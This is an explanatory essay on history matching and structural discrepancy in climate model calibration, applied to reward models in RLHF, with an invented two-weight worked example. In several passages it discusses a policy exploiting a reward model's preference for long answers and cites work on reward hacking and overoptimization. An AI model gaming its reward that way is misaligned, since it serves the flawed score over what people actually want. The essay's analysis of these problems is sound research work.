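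Yang and colleagues tried it on CAM6, the atmosphere component of a widely used American climate model, in a version where a neural network computes how rain forms in warm clouds. They had 100 three-year runs that varied 34 parameters at once, including how fast ice falls and how large ice crystals grow before they count as snow. The 84 targets were averages over 14 latitude bands of six quantities: sunlight absorbed, heat radiated to space, the effect of clouds on each of these, rainfall and water vapour. To keep the test simple, they treated the observations as exact.

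None of the 100 runs correctly simulated the global averages of both heat radiated to space and heat trapped by clouds. Settings that improved one made the other worse.

### One tolerance for every target

An invented example shows how accepting a larger error can go wrong. A parameter θ between 0 and 1 controls two outputs. The first is 10θ, with an observed value of 5, and the second is 2θ, with an observed value of 6. Setting θ to 0.5 matches the first observation exactly, but no setting matches the second, because 2θ can't exceed 2.

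If the modeller allows the same error on both outputs, no setting falls within the tolerance until it reaches about 4.2, and then only θ = 0.92 does. At that setting, the first output is 9.2 instead of 5, while the second has risen only from 1 to 1.8, still far below 6.

Dropping the second output restores θ = 0.5. A tolerance of 5 on the second output and a small one on the first would also keep that setting. In the implausibility formula, dropping a target is the same as giving it an unlimited tolerance. To set a finite tolerance instead, a modeller needs to know how large the structural error in that target is.

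### Finding the targets that the model can't reach

Yang and colleagues distinguish intrinsic structural error, the real gap that no parameter setting closes, from detectable structural error, the gap that remains after allowing for uncertainty in the emulator and the observations. Suppose the model can produce at most 10 and the observed value is 12. If the emulator's standard deviation is 0.5, allowing two standard deviations raises the limit to 11, so the error is detectable. If the standard deviation is 1.5, the limit rises to 13 and the error is not detectable.

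The method has four steps:

1. For each target, find the two parameters that predict it best, and fit an emulator to those two alone. A hundred runs can cover two parameters with a 10-by-10 grid, but for three parameters they allow only about five values of each.
2. Draw a million candidate settings. For each target, keep those whose predicted value is within two standard deviations of the observation. Drop any target that would rule out nearly all the candidates by itself.
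3. Group the targets that depend on the same two parameters. If no candidate satisfies a whole group, drop the target that conflicts with the most others, and repeat until some candidates survive.
4. Outline the surviving region for each pair of parameters. Then draw new candidates for all 34 parameters and discard those that fall outside any of the outlines, applying one outline at a time.

In one group, heat trapped by clouds between 65° and 70° south appeared in three of the four conflicting pairs, so the method dropped it first.

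The last step can leave no candidates, either because the targets contradict one another or because the acceptable region is so small that every candidate missed it. If the observations restrict each of five parameters to 5% of its range, the region is 0.05⁵ of the original space, or about 3 parts in 10 million. A million random candidates would all miss it about 73% of the time.

When the method finds no acceptable candidates, it therefore draws about 100 times as many. In the example, 100 million candidates would include about 31 acceptable ones. If there are still none, the method attributes the failure to structural error and drops targets from the latest group until some candidates are acceptable. This test can also be wrong, because with seven parameters restricted to 5% each, even 100 million candidates would probably include no acceptable ones. The order in which the method applies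 the outlines also affects which targets it drops.

To check the method, Yang and colleagues treated one of the 100 runs as the observations and tried to recover its settings from the others. In ten such tests, the true values always lay within the estimated ranges. These tests contained no structural error, because the "observations" came from the model itself.

### Three ways to run the second round

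Yang and colleagues dropped two targets in the first round, rainfall and water vapour between 60° and 70° south. The round reduced the parameter space to 0.29% of its original volume, equivalent to shortening all 34 ranges by about 16%. They then ran the second round three ways, each with narrower bands of latitude and 90 new settings. The strict version kept the two-standard-deviation rule. Another version also dropped every target for heat trapped by clouds. The loose version widened the rule to 2.5 standard deviations and dropped a target at the outset only if it left less than 1% of the candidates, instead of 5%.

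The table compares one of the best runs from each version with the same model at CAM6's standard settings. The figures are root-mean-square errors, so lower is better.

| Run | Heat radiated to space (W/m²) | Heat trapped by clouds (W/m²) | Rainfall (mm/day) | Cloud cover (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 6.5 | 4.5 | 1.05 | 12.8 |
| Strict | 5.9 | 4.4 | 0.94 | 15.6 |
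| Trapped heat dropped | 5.9 | 7.4 | 1.10 | 18.7 |
| Loose | 5.6 | 5.7 | 1.08 | 15.6 |

Under the looser rule, many observations, including those of absorbed sunlight across most latitudes, no longer ruled out any candidates. A modeller who overstates the emulator's uncertainty can lose useful data this way.

The other, more surprising problem was that near 50° north, the loose runs varied less in the heat trapped by clouds but were further from the observations. Yang and colleagues traced this to rainfall between 45° and 50° south, a target the strict version had dropped because hardly any setting could match it. The loose version restored this target, which alone confined the size at which ice becomes snow to a narrow range. Sizes in that range compensated for an error elsewhere in the model but made the clouds near 50° north less accurate.

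The loose version changed two rules at once, so their effects are harder to separate. But the wider rule alone should have left a wider range of settings, so readmitting the rainfall target is the more likely cause. Yang and colleagues warn that the result isn't evidence against tolerance in general, because their method gives every target equal weight. One loose run also had a smaller total error in the global radiation averages than either of the two best strict runs.

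This result would apply to a reward model only if its developers fit several kinds of human judgment with the same weights and the network could not represent at least one of those kinds.

### When the dropped target is the one that matters

Yang and colleagues had left cloud cover and cloud water out of the fit from the start, because CAM is known to simulate them badly. The best strict run beat the standard settings on all six quantities used in the fit, but its error in cloud cover was 15.6 points, compared with 12.8 for the standard settings. Someone using the model to study cloud cover might reasonably prefer the standard settings.

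Dropping heat trapped by clouds had a similar drawback. The global average of heat radiated to space became almost exactly right, but its error across the map was no smaller than in the strict run, and the error in trapped heat rose by two thirds.

The argument for excluding a region is that its neighbours carry much of the same information. This is reasonable when the model fails in one latitude band, but not when it gets a quantity wrong nearly everywhere. The second step's rule also can't distinguish targets the model can barely match from unusually informative ones, since both eliminate most candidates. Yang and colleagues make that step optional and suggest protecting global targets such as the energy balance.

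Excluding difficult judgments from a reward model's training would be safe only if the remaining judgments covered the same qualities, or if nobody used the scores where those qualities matter.

### The Amazon forest in FAMOUS

FAMOUS is a fast, coarse version of a British climate model. With its standard settings, forests cover roughly the right area in Central Africa, South East Asia and North America, but about 30% of the Amazon region instead of 60%. *The impact of structural error on parameter constraint in a climate model* (McNeall, Williams and colleagues, 2016) used 100 runs that varied seven land-surface parameters, such as the nitrogen in leaves, to test whether better settings could correct this.

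Settings that gave the right forest cover in the Amazon gave about 30 percentage points too much in the other tropical forests. When the team required all four forests to match, with no allowance for structural error, 12% of the parameter space survived, not including the standard settings. The surviving settings were mostly near the edges of the space, where emulators tend to be uncertain, and generally gave too little forest in the Amazon and too much elsewhere.

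McNeall and colleagues then assumed that the model grows 30 points too little forest in the Amazon, with a standard deviation of 3 points. This left 57% of the space. But they had taken the 30 points from the error at the standard settings, so those settings were bound to fit the Amazon. The Amazon data couldn't show whether the error came from the settings or the model, just as measurements of the machine with friction couldn't separate its slope from its discrepancy. The better evidence for the standard settings was that they worked for the other three forests.

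Much of the error came from the simulated climate. *Correcting a bias in a climate model with an augmented emulator* (McNeall, Williams and colleagues, 2020) added local temperature and rainfall to the emulator's inputs and trained it on all three tropical forests together, so that it could predict how much forest the model would grow in the observed climate. The simulated Amazon was much too hot and slightly too dry. Correcting this reduced the shortfall in forest cover at the standard settings from 28 percentage points to 8. Of the settings acceptable for at least one tropical forest, the share acceptable for all three rose from 2.6% to 31%.

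The team concluded that they didn't need to assume a further structural error in the land-surface model. But the correction increased the shortfall in Central Africa from 3 points to 11, perhaps because few runs had a climate like the one observed there. It also assumes that all tropical forests respond to climate the same way. A missing process, such as deep roots that reach water in dry periods, could still explain part of the error.

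Dropping the Amazon as a target in 2016 would have protected the land-surface settings, but the model would still have had half the forest it should. McNeall and colleagues consider a realistic Amazon essential for projecting the forest's future, so modellers making those projections would have dropped the target they cared about most. Finding the cause of the error helped more than excluding the Amazon or tolerating the error would have.

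A similar repair could work for a reward model if its error came from a faulty input that developers could measure and correct separately, such as an inaccurate transcript of a spoken answer.

### Errors that cancel

If the modellers had instead tuned the tree parameters to match the Amazon, overly vigorous trees would have compensated for the overly hot simulated weather. The forest would have looked right until someone corrected that weather or simulated a different climate.

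McNeall and colleagues cite a case of this kind from another climate model, GFDL-CM3, in which two plausible cloud settings gave similar present-day climates but significantly different changes over the historical period. Errors can also cancel within a global average, which is the risk NEMO's modellers checked for. The original CAM6, with its standard settings, has a smaller global error in heat radiated to space than the best strict run (2.8 against 3.4 W/m²), but larger errors across the map.

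Even a model with no structural error can match observations with the wrong settings. Paul and Proistosescu (2026), in *Optimizing Objective Model Calibration Approaches using Single Column Models*, generated artificial observations from a version of CAM6 that simulates a single column of air, so they knew the true values of all 31 parameters they varied. The best-fitting settings greatly reduced the mismatch with these observations but did not recover the true values. A Bayesian method recovered some parameters more consistently.

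This would matter for a reward model if two of its errors cancelled out on the labelled answers and a policy could change the feature causing one error without changing the feature causing the other.

### Sizing the discrepancy beforehand

Giving each target its own tolerance avoids the problem in the invented example, but the modeller has to choose the size of each tolerance. The statistician Jonathan Rougier thinks modellers must assess a climate model's imperfections if they use it to make probability statements about the climate. They can do this in several ways.

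The simplest way to estimate the size of the discrepancy is to ask an expert. mogp-emulator's documentation recommends listing the model's known defects and asking how much repairing each one would change the output. If the effects of the repairs are independent, their variances add. Suppose three repairs would typically change a regional temperature by 0.3, 0.4 and 1.2 degrees. The discrepancy then has a standard deviation of √(0.09 + 0.16 + 1.44) = 1.3 degrees. The method depends on the expert's list, which can't include defects that nobody has discovered.

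Experiments on the simulator can replace some of this judgment. Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming (2025), in *Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models*, call the part that such experiments can measure internal discrepancy, and everything else external discrepancy. To measure the internal part at a setting x, the modeller changes things that are normally fixed, such as the starting conditions or the accuracy of the equation solver. After k such changes, d₁ to d_k, the variance is:

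V(x) = Σ [f(x, d_j) − average]² / (k − 1)

The modeller repeats this at other settings and, if V(x) varies, fits an emulator to it.

Goldstein and colleagues demonstrate the method on a three-parameter predator-prey model. They first set the discrepancy at a cautious 15% of the output, which ruled out all but 60 of 750 runs. At those 60 settings, they varied the starting numbers of animals and let the birth, death and predation rates drift over time. The starting numbers mattered most early in the simulation, while the drifting rates sometimes mattered more later. At the setting they examined most closely, the total discrepancy was well below 15%, even after they added 2% for external discrepancy. The errors at different times were also strongly correlated, which a flat 15% doesn't represent.

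The example favoured the method because "reality" was another computer simulation whose rates did drift. The 2% was a nominal figure that no experiment on the simulator could have checked.

With enough observations, a modeller can estimate the external part of the discrepancy from the mismatch between model and observations. mogp-emulator's documentation suggests finding the runs that fit acceptably with no discrepancy, relaxing the cutoff if there are none, and then adding just enough discrepancy to bring them all within three standard deviations. If the worst of these runs misses by 6 and the observation error is 1, the total standard deviation must be 2, so the discrepancy's standard deviation is √(4 − 1), or about 1.7. The documentation warns that an estimate of zero doesn't mean the model is perfect, because the parameter values may be compensating for its errors.

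Developers could use experiments of this kind to estimate the size of a reward model's discrepancy only if they could vary the choices they normally fix, such as the labelling instructions, and had separate evidence about the errors that those variations do not affect.

### Other climate models as a measure of error

None of these methods directly measures the error in a projection, because nobody has observations of the future. The UK climate projections of 2009 used other climate models in place of those observations. At a planning meeting, Sexton (2005), in *Climate Predictions with imperfect models*, had started from the assumption that some setting gives the best version of a model, but that even this version differs from the real climate. To estimate the difference, Sexton and colleagues treated each of several other models as if it were the real climate. They looked for the settings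 of their own model that came closest to it, and used the remaining differences as a sample of the discrepancy. The other models also simulate the future, so this gave an estimate for the projections as well as for the past.

The weakness of comparing models with each other is that their shared errors cancel, as they do when reward models are compared. For example, suppose the best version of a model gives a regional temperature of 16.0°C, and four other models give 15.4, 15.8, 16.3 and 16.5°C. The root-mean-square gap between the first model and the others is 0.43°C. If the true temperature is 14.0°C, the first model's error is 2°C, more than four times that gap.

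A thermometer would expose the mistake if the models were estimating today's temperature, but the modeller would have only the models for the temperature in 2080. *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations from multiple climate models* (2017) therefore separates the uncertainty due to choices in model design from model inadequacy, which includes processes that the models lack. Adding more models wouldn't necessarily help. *Towards reliable projections of global mean surface temperature* (2021) explains that researchers call such collections "ensembles of opportunity" because nobody designed them to cover the range of possible models.

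Differences between reward models could measure one model's discrepancy only if the models' errors were independent. Among other things, this would require that the models weren't all trained on ratings from people who make the same mistakes.

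## Applying history matching to a reward model: a worked example

A reward model with only two weights is small enough to history-match by hand. The example below is constructed, and all its numbers are invented. The model scores an answer as

score = a × (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not) + b × (length in hundreds of words)

Differences between scores are log-odds, as in the Bradley–Terry model. People make three kinds of comparison:

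| Comparison | Model's prediction | People's log-odds | Share of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer over an incorrect one of equal length | a | 2.0 | 88% |
| Correct answer over another that is 100 words shorter | b | 0.3 | 57% |
| Incorrect answer over a correct one that is 300 words shorter | −a + 3b | 0.3 | 57% |

Weights of a = 2.0 and b = 0.3 match the comparisons of correctness and of length exactly. For the long incorrect answer they predict −2.0 + 3 × 0.3 = −1.1, so only 25% of raters should choose it. In fact 57% do, perhaps because they overlook mistakes in long answers.

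### Ruling out weights

The developers accept a mismatch with a standard deviation of 0.05, and they discard any setting with an implausibility above 3 on any comparison. The standard error of a log-odds from n judgments is 1/√(np(1 − p)), so 238 judgments of correctness, 409 of length and 102 of the long incorrect answer give standard errors of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2. The model takes no time to run, so there is no emulator variance to add. The combined standard deviations are:

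- correctness: √(0.2² + 0.05²) = 0.206
- length: √(0.1² + 0.05²) = 0.112
- long incorrect answer: √(0.2² + 0.05²) = 0.206

Three standard deviations either side of people's log-odds leave these ranges:

- a between 1.38 and 2.62
- b between −0.04 and 0.64
- −a + 3b between −0.32 and 0.92

The setting a = 1.4, b = 0.6 survives. Its implausibility is 0.6/0.206 = 2.9 on correctness and 0.3/0.112 = 2.7 on length. It predicts −1.4 + 1.8 = 0.4 for the long incorrect answer, where its implausibility is 0.1/0.206 = 0.5. The setting a = 2.0, b = 0.3 fails because its prediction for the long incorrect answer is off by 1.4, or 6.8 standard deviations. The surviving settings fill a triangle with corners at (a, b) = (1.38, 0.35), (1.38, 0.64) and (2.22, 0.64). All of them give length more weight than the 0.3 measured directly from human judgments.

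Now the developers collect about 7,100 judgments instead of 750, enough to bring every standard error down to 0.05. If people's log-odds stay the same, each combined standard deviation is √(0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.071, and the ranges shrink:

- a between 1.79 and 2.21
- b between 0.09 and 0.51
- −a + 3b between 0.09 and 0.51

The highest value of −a + 3b that the first two ranges allow is −1.79 + 3 × 0.51, or about −0.25. The comparison with the long incorrect answer requires a value of at least 0.09, so every setting is ruled out.

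The reason is that the model's three predictions are tied together. Whatever the weights,

(−a + 3b) + a − 3b = 0

whereas people's log-odds give 0.3 + 2.0 − 3 × 0.3 = 1.4. The 1.4 is a structural discrepancy. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training would give no such warning. With unlimited labels, divided equally among the three comparisons, it would settle on a = 1.76 and b = 0.65 and report almost no uncertainty.

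### Raising the tolerance

The developers could respond by accepting a larger error. To reproduce people's answers, the misses on the three comparisons have to make up the 1.4 between them, and a miss on length counts three times. If the combined standard deviation is s, each miss can be at most 3s, so some setting survives only if

3s + 3s + 3 × 3s = 15s ≥ 1.4

This requires s to be at least 0.0933. A tolerance of 0.08 gives s = √(0.05² + 0.08²) = 0.0943, which is just enough. The surviving values of a now lie between 1.717 and 1.732, and those of b between 0.578 and 0.583. At a = 1.72 and b = 0.58, the model misses every comparison by 0.28, which gives an implausibility of 2.97.

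The accepted length weight, 0.58, is almost twice the 0.3 people showed when they compared two correct answers. As in the CAM6 runs, a parameter has compensated for an error elsewhere in the model. With weights of 2.0 for correctness and 0.3 for length, an incorrect answer has to be 667 words longer than a correct one to outscore it, but with the accepted weights of 1.72 and 0.58, it only has to be 297 words longer.

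Checking the comparisons one at a time also delayed detection of the problem. With the original 750 judgments, the quantity that should be zero was 1.4, with a combined standard deviation of √(0.206² + 0.206² + 9 × 0.112²) = 0.44. That is 3.15 standard deviations from zero, already beyond the cut. The same check rejects the tolerance of 0.08, at 4.5 standard deviations. This check assumes that the errors on the three comparisons are independent. A larger reward model also has too many such relations to write out by hand.

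If the space is empty, either the model or the targets may need to change. The developers could add a weight c for each hundred words of an incorrect answer. Setting c to 1.4/3 = 0.47 fits all three comparisons exactly and gives a new, testable prediction that 68% of people should prefer an incorrect answer to another that is 100 words shorter. But if people choose the long incorrect answer because they miss its mistakes, the extra weight builds the same error into the reward model. The developers would do better to repeat that comparison with raters who have time to check the facts. If those raters' log-odds were near −1.1, the original two weights would be adequate.

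### Matching whole training runs

An emulator becomes necessary when each run takes a lot of compute. Suppose the developers want to know which reward weights produce a good policy. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) trains language models on a weighted sum of rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, and adjusts the weights during training. A history match would instead treat the weights and the KL penalty β as fixed but unknown settings. The simulator is the whole training process, and its outputs are people's ratings of the resulting policy.

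The optimal policy depends only on the ratio of reward to β, so doubling all three weights and β leaves it unchanged. The developers can therefore fix the weight on accuracy at 1, leaving the other two weights and β as the three free parameters.

The rest of this plan is also constructed:

1. **Targets.** Each policy answers 400 new prompts. Raters spend ten minutes on each answer, with access to sources. The developers want factual errors in at most 8% of answers, at least 85% of answers rated clear, and equal numbers of complaints that answers are too long and too short. The hmer package for history matching accepts targets stated as ranges, so a policy with fewer errors than required still passes.
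2. **Design.** Iskauskas and colleagues, who wrote the package, recommend at least ten runs per parameter. A Latin hypercube supplies 30 settings, with β spaced on a logarithmic scale. The developers train five of these settings three times each, which makes 40 runs.
3. **Emulators.** They fit one emulator per target and predict each setting from the others. The dangerous mistake is to rule out a setting whose actual run was acceptable. Keeping a bad setting only costs a later run.
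4. **Waves.** They discard settings with an implausibility above 3 and place 40 new runs in the space that remains.
5. **Stopping.** They stop when the emulators are no longer a major source of uncertainty, when no setting survives or when they have enough acceptable policies.

The repeated runs are essential because training the same setting twice can produce different policies. In *DataFlex-RL* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a Llama model's average benchmark score by 10.25 points over 12 random seeds, with a 95% interval from 7.75 to 12.33. That width suggests single runs differed by around 4 points. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained three models on each of two reward objectives and measured how much a model's actions depended on its stated reasoning. The runs differed from one another more than the objectives did, and under one objective the effect changed sign across runs. *KL-Regularised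 Q-Learning* (2025) varied the KL penalty and found that reward did not change smoothly with distance from the starting policy, which the paper attributes to noise in training.

The implausibility formula therefore needs another variance in its denominator. Suppose the measured error rate has a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points between runs at one setting, and the tolerance is 2 points. Together they give a standard deviation of 3.2 points. An emulator uncertainty of 1 point would raise this only to 3.35 points, so further waves would rule out little more, and the developers could stop.

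### What the runs would cost

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) gives an idea of the compute required. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems, with runs of three main sizes.

| GPU-hours per run | One wave of 40 runs | Three waves |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 160,000 | 480,000 |
| 16,000 | 640,000 | 1.9 million |
| 100,000 | 4 million | 12 million |

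Three waves of even the smallest runs would take more GPU-hours than their entire study, which used a little over 400,000. The ratings would also take 8,000 hours of people's time.

Stopping runs early could save about half the computing. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of a 16,000-hour run and used it to predict the rest. But they were predicting the share of maths problems solved, and their curve can only rise and level off, so it would miss any later fall in human approval caused by overoptimization. It would be safer to run most of the design on a small model and use a few large runs to learn how the small and large models differ, as Williamson and colleagues did with the coarse version of NEMO.

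Developers could also skip training in the first wave. Since the formula for the optimal policy is known, they can rate one pool of answers from the starting model and reweight the ratings for each setting. This works only when the policy stays close to the starting model. At a KL divergence of 1, a hundred rated answers to a prompt are equivalent to at most 37 equally weighted ones, and at a divergence of 5, to less than one.

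With so few parameters, the developers could also use a simple grid instead of history matching. A grid with five values of each parameter takes 125 runs, about as many as three waves. If 2% of the space is acceptable, the grid puts two or three runs there, whereas a third wave could put most of its 40 runs in or near that region. This helps if the developers want several acceptable policies to choose from, but not if they want only one.

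### Billions of weights, few targets

Applying the method to a reward model's own weights is much harder because finding weights worth testing takes a lot of computing, even though scoring answers with them takes little. If the targets restricted each of 100 independent directions in weight space to half its range, only about one random candidate in 10³⁰ would pass.

The surviving settings would also differ widely. Suppose a reward model's final layer multiplies 4,096 features by 4,096 weights, and everything below that layer is fixed. Three hundred human targets constrain at most 300 combinations of those weights and leave at least 3,796 directions free. If a new answer differs from the one it is compared with along a free direction, surviving settings can give it almost any score. Developers could limit the size of the weights, but the limit would then determine much of the result.

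In practice, researchers would have to train reward models to find ones that have not been ruled out, as they do when building ensembles. Models trained from the same pretrained model may all come from one small region of the space that has not been ruled out.

Even a complete search can't prevent errors when a policy produces answers unlike those people compared. In the two-weight example, an incorrect answer that is 1,000 words longer than a correct one has a lead of −a + 10b, which ranges from 2.2 to 5.0 across the original triangle of surviving settings. Every surviving setting therefore predicts that at least 90% of people would choose the incorrect answer. Nobody has asked people about such an answer, and its length may well tire them. The predictions agree because every setting has the value of length rising in a straight line.

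Matching whole training runs handles this better, because people rate the answers that each policy writes. If a policy exploited long answers, raters would complain about the length, and the developers would rule out the setting that produced it. This works only for policies like those in the runs. If the final training run lasts ten times as long as the others, its policy may write answers unlike any from those runs.

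### Feasible reward sets

The closest existing idea comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, so *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) estimates the feasible reward set, which contains every reward under which the expert's policy is optimal. Like history matching, this leaves the choice of a single setting until later, if it is needed at all.

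Unlike the set left by history matching, a feasible reward set is never empty, because a reward that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. If the assumptions about the expert are wrong, the set may shrink to useless rewards, but it can't reveal a structural discrepancy by becoming empty.

*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) gives an example of how fragile the feasible set is. An expert chooses between two actions in each of S states, and the reward model has one weight θ, the reward for the first action. If the expert always takes the first action, every θ from 0 to 1 is feasible. If the expert takes the other action in even one state, only θ = 0 is feasible. An algorithm therefore has to observe the expert in all S states to determine which set is right. In a language model, every unfinished text is a state, so a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷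 states after ten tokens.

Lazzati and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of how much reward the expert loses compared with the best policy. An expert who deviates in one of 1,000 equally likely states loses only 0.001 when θ is 1, so allowing a small loss keeps that reward. This allowance resembles a tolerance for error, but unlike implausibility, it doesn't divide the loss by the uncertainty in the data.

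A more recent version, by Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, comes closer still. They assume several imperfect experts, state in advance how far each may fall short, and keep only the rewards consistent with all of these limits. In one test, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model learned from five simulated experts, each of which could use only one of five arithmetic tools. The learned scorer preferred the right answer to a near miss 75% of the time, while a standard method that pooled the data averaged 32%. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown in practice, and suggest starting with generous ones and tightening them gradually. Climate modellers face the same judgment when they choose a tolerance.

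*A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extends feasible sets to pairwise comparisons by turning the comparisons into linear constraints, with no Bradley–Terry assumption. This makes the set easier to compute and avoids one source of structural error. But constraints that record only which answer people prefer would miss the discrepancy in the two-weight example, because it appears only in the sizes of the preferences. The constraints would require a > 0, b > 0 and 3b > a, which a = 1 and b = 0.5 satisfy.

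### Training against every surviving reward

Once developers have a set of rewards, they can train a policy to do well under the worst of them. *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) does this with a set of reward models that fit the comparisons nearly as well as the best one. The set reflects estimation error, so it should shrink toward the best fit as labels accumulate. *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) instead allows for error in the model of people's preferences, and guards against every preference pattern within a fixed distance of that model. The distance serves as a tolerance that someone has to choose.

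Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several cautious rules are versions of one formula:

cautious reward = −β log E[e^(−r/β)]

The average is over the possible rewards r for an answer. Suppose an answer's reward is equally likely to be 1 or 3. With β = 1, the cautious reward is 1.57. It approaches the mean, 2, as β grows and the minimum, 1, as β nears zero. If the possible rewards follow a normal distribution, the formula becomes the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. Developers already use this variance penalty.

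Only the minimum can be computed from a history match alone, because the other versions need a probability for each reward, which history matching doesn't supply. The minimum doesn't help when all the surviving settings share an error. For example, every surviving setting gives the incorrect answer that is 1,000 words longer a lead of at least 2.2, so even the most cautious policy would prefer it.

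Minimax regret, which minimizes the largest possible loss from choosing the wrong option, has a related limit. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out that a guarantee of low regret over one set of available policies doesn't generally hold for another. For example, a guarantee for answers of up to 400 words would not cover a policy that can write 2,000-word answers.

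The surviving set may be more useful for deciding what to ask people next. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) considers the policies that could still be optimal given the uncertainty in a linear reward's weights. It shows theoretically that comparing behaviour from two well-chosen policies in this set bounds the total loss during learning, assuming that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Choosing comparisons this way resembles choosing runs for the next wave.

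### Whether anyone has tried it

Nobody seems to have published a history match of a reward model. *Parallel Automatic History Matching Algorithm Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) works in the other direction, using reinforcement learning to search for settings of an oil-reservoir simulator.

The closest precedent is in Bayesian statistics, where *Using history matching for prior choice* (Wang, Nott and colleagues, 2016) applies history matching to the choice of a prior distribution. An expert names some hypothetical results that would be surprising and others that would not, and the method discards every prior that conflicts with these judgments. In the paper's simplest example, the unknown is a probability, and the prior is a normal distribution for its log-odds. A very wide prior puts most of its weight on probabilities near 0 and 1, even though it looks neutral, so an expert who would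 be surprised by such extremes can rule it out.

If history matching rules out every prior, none of the chosen form agrees with the expert. Wang and colleagues search over a prior's few adjustable settings rather than all the parameters of the statistical model. Developers would be making the same choice if they searched over a few reward weights and a KL penalty and left the network's own weights to ordinary training.
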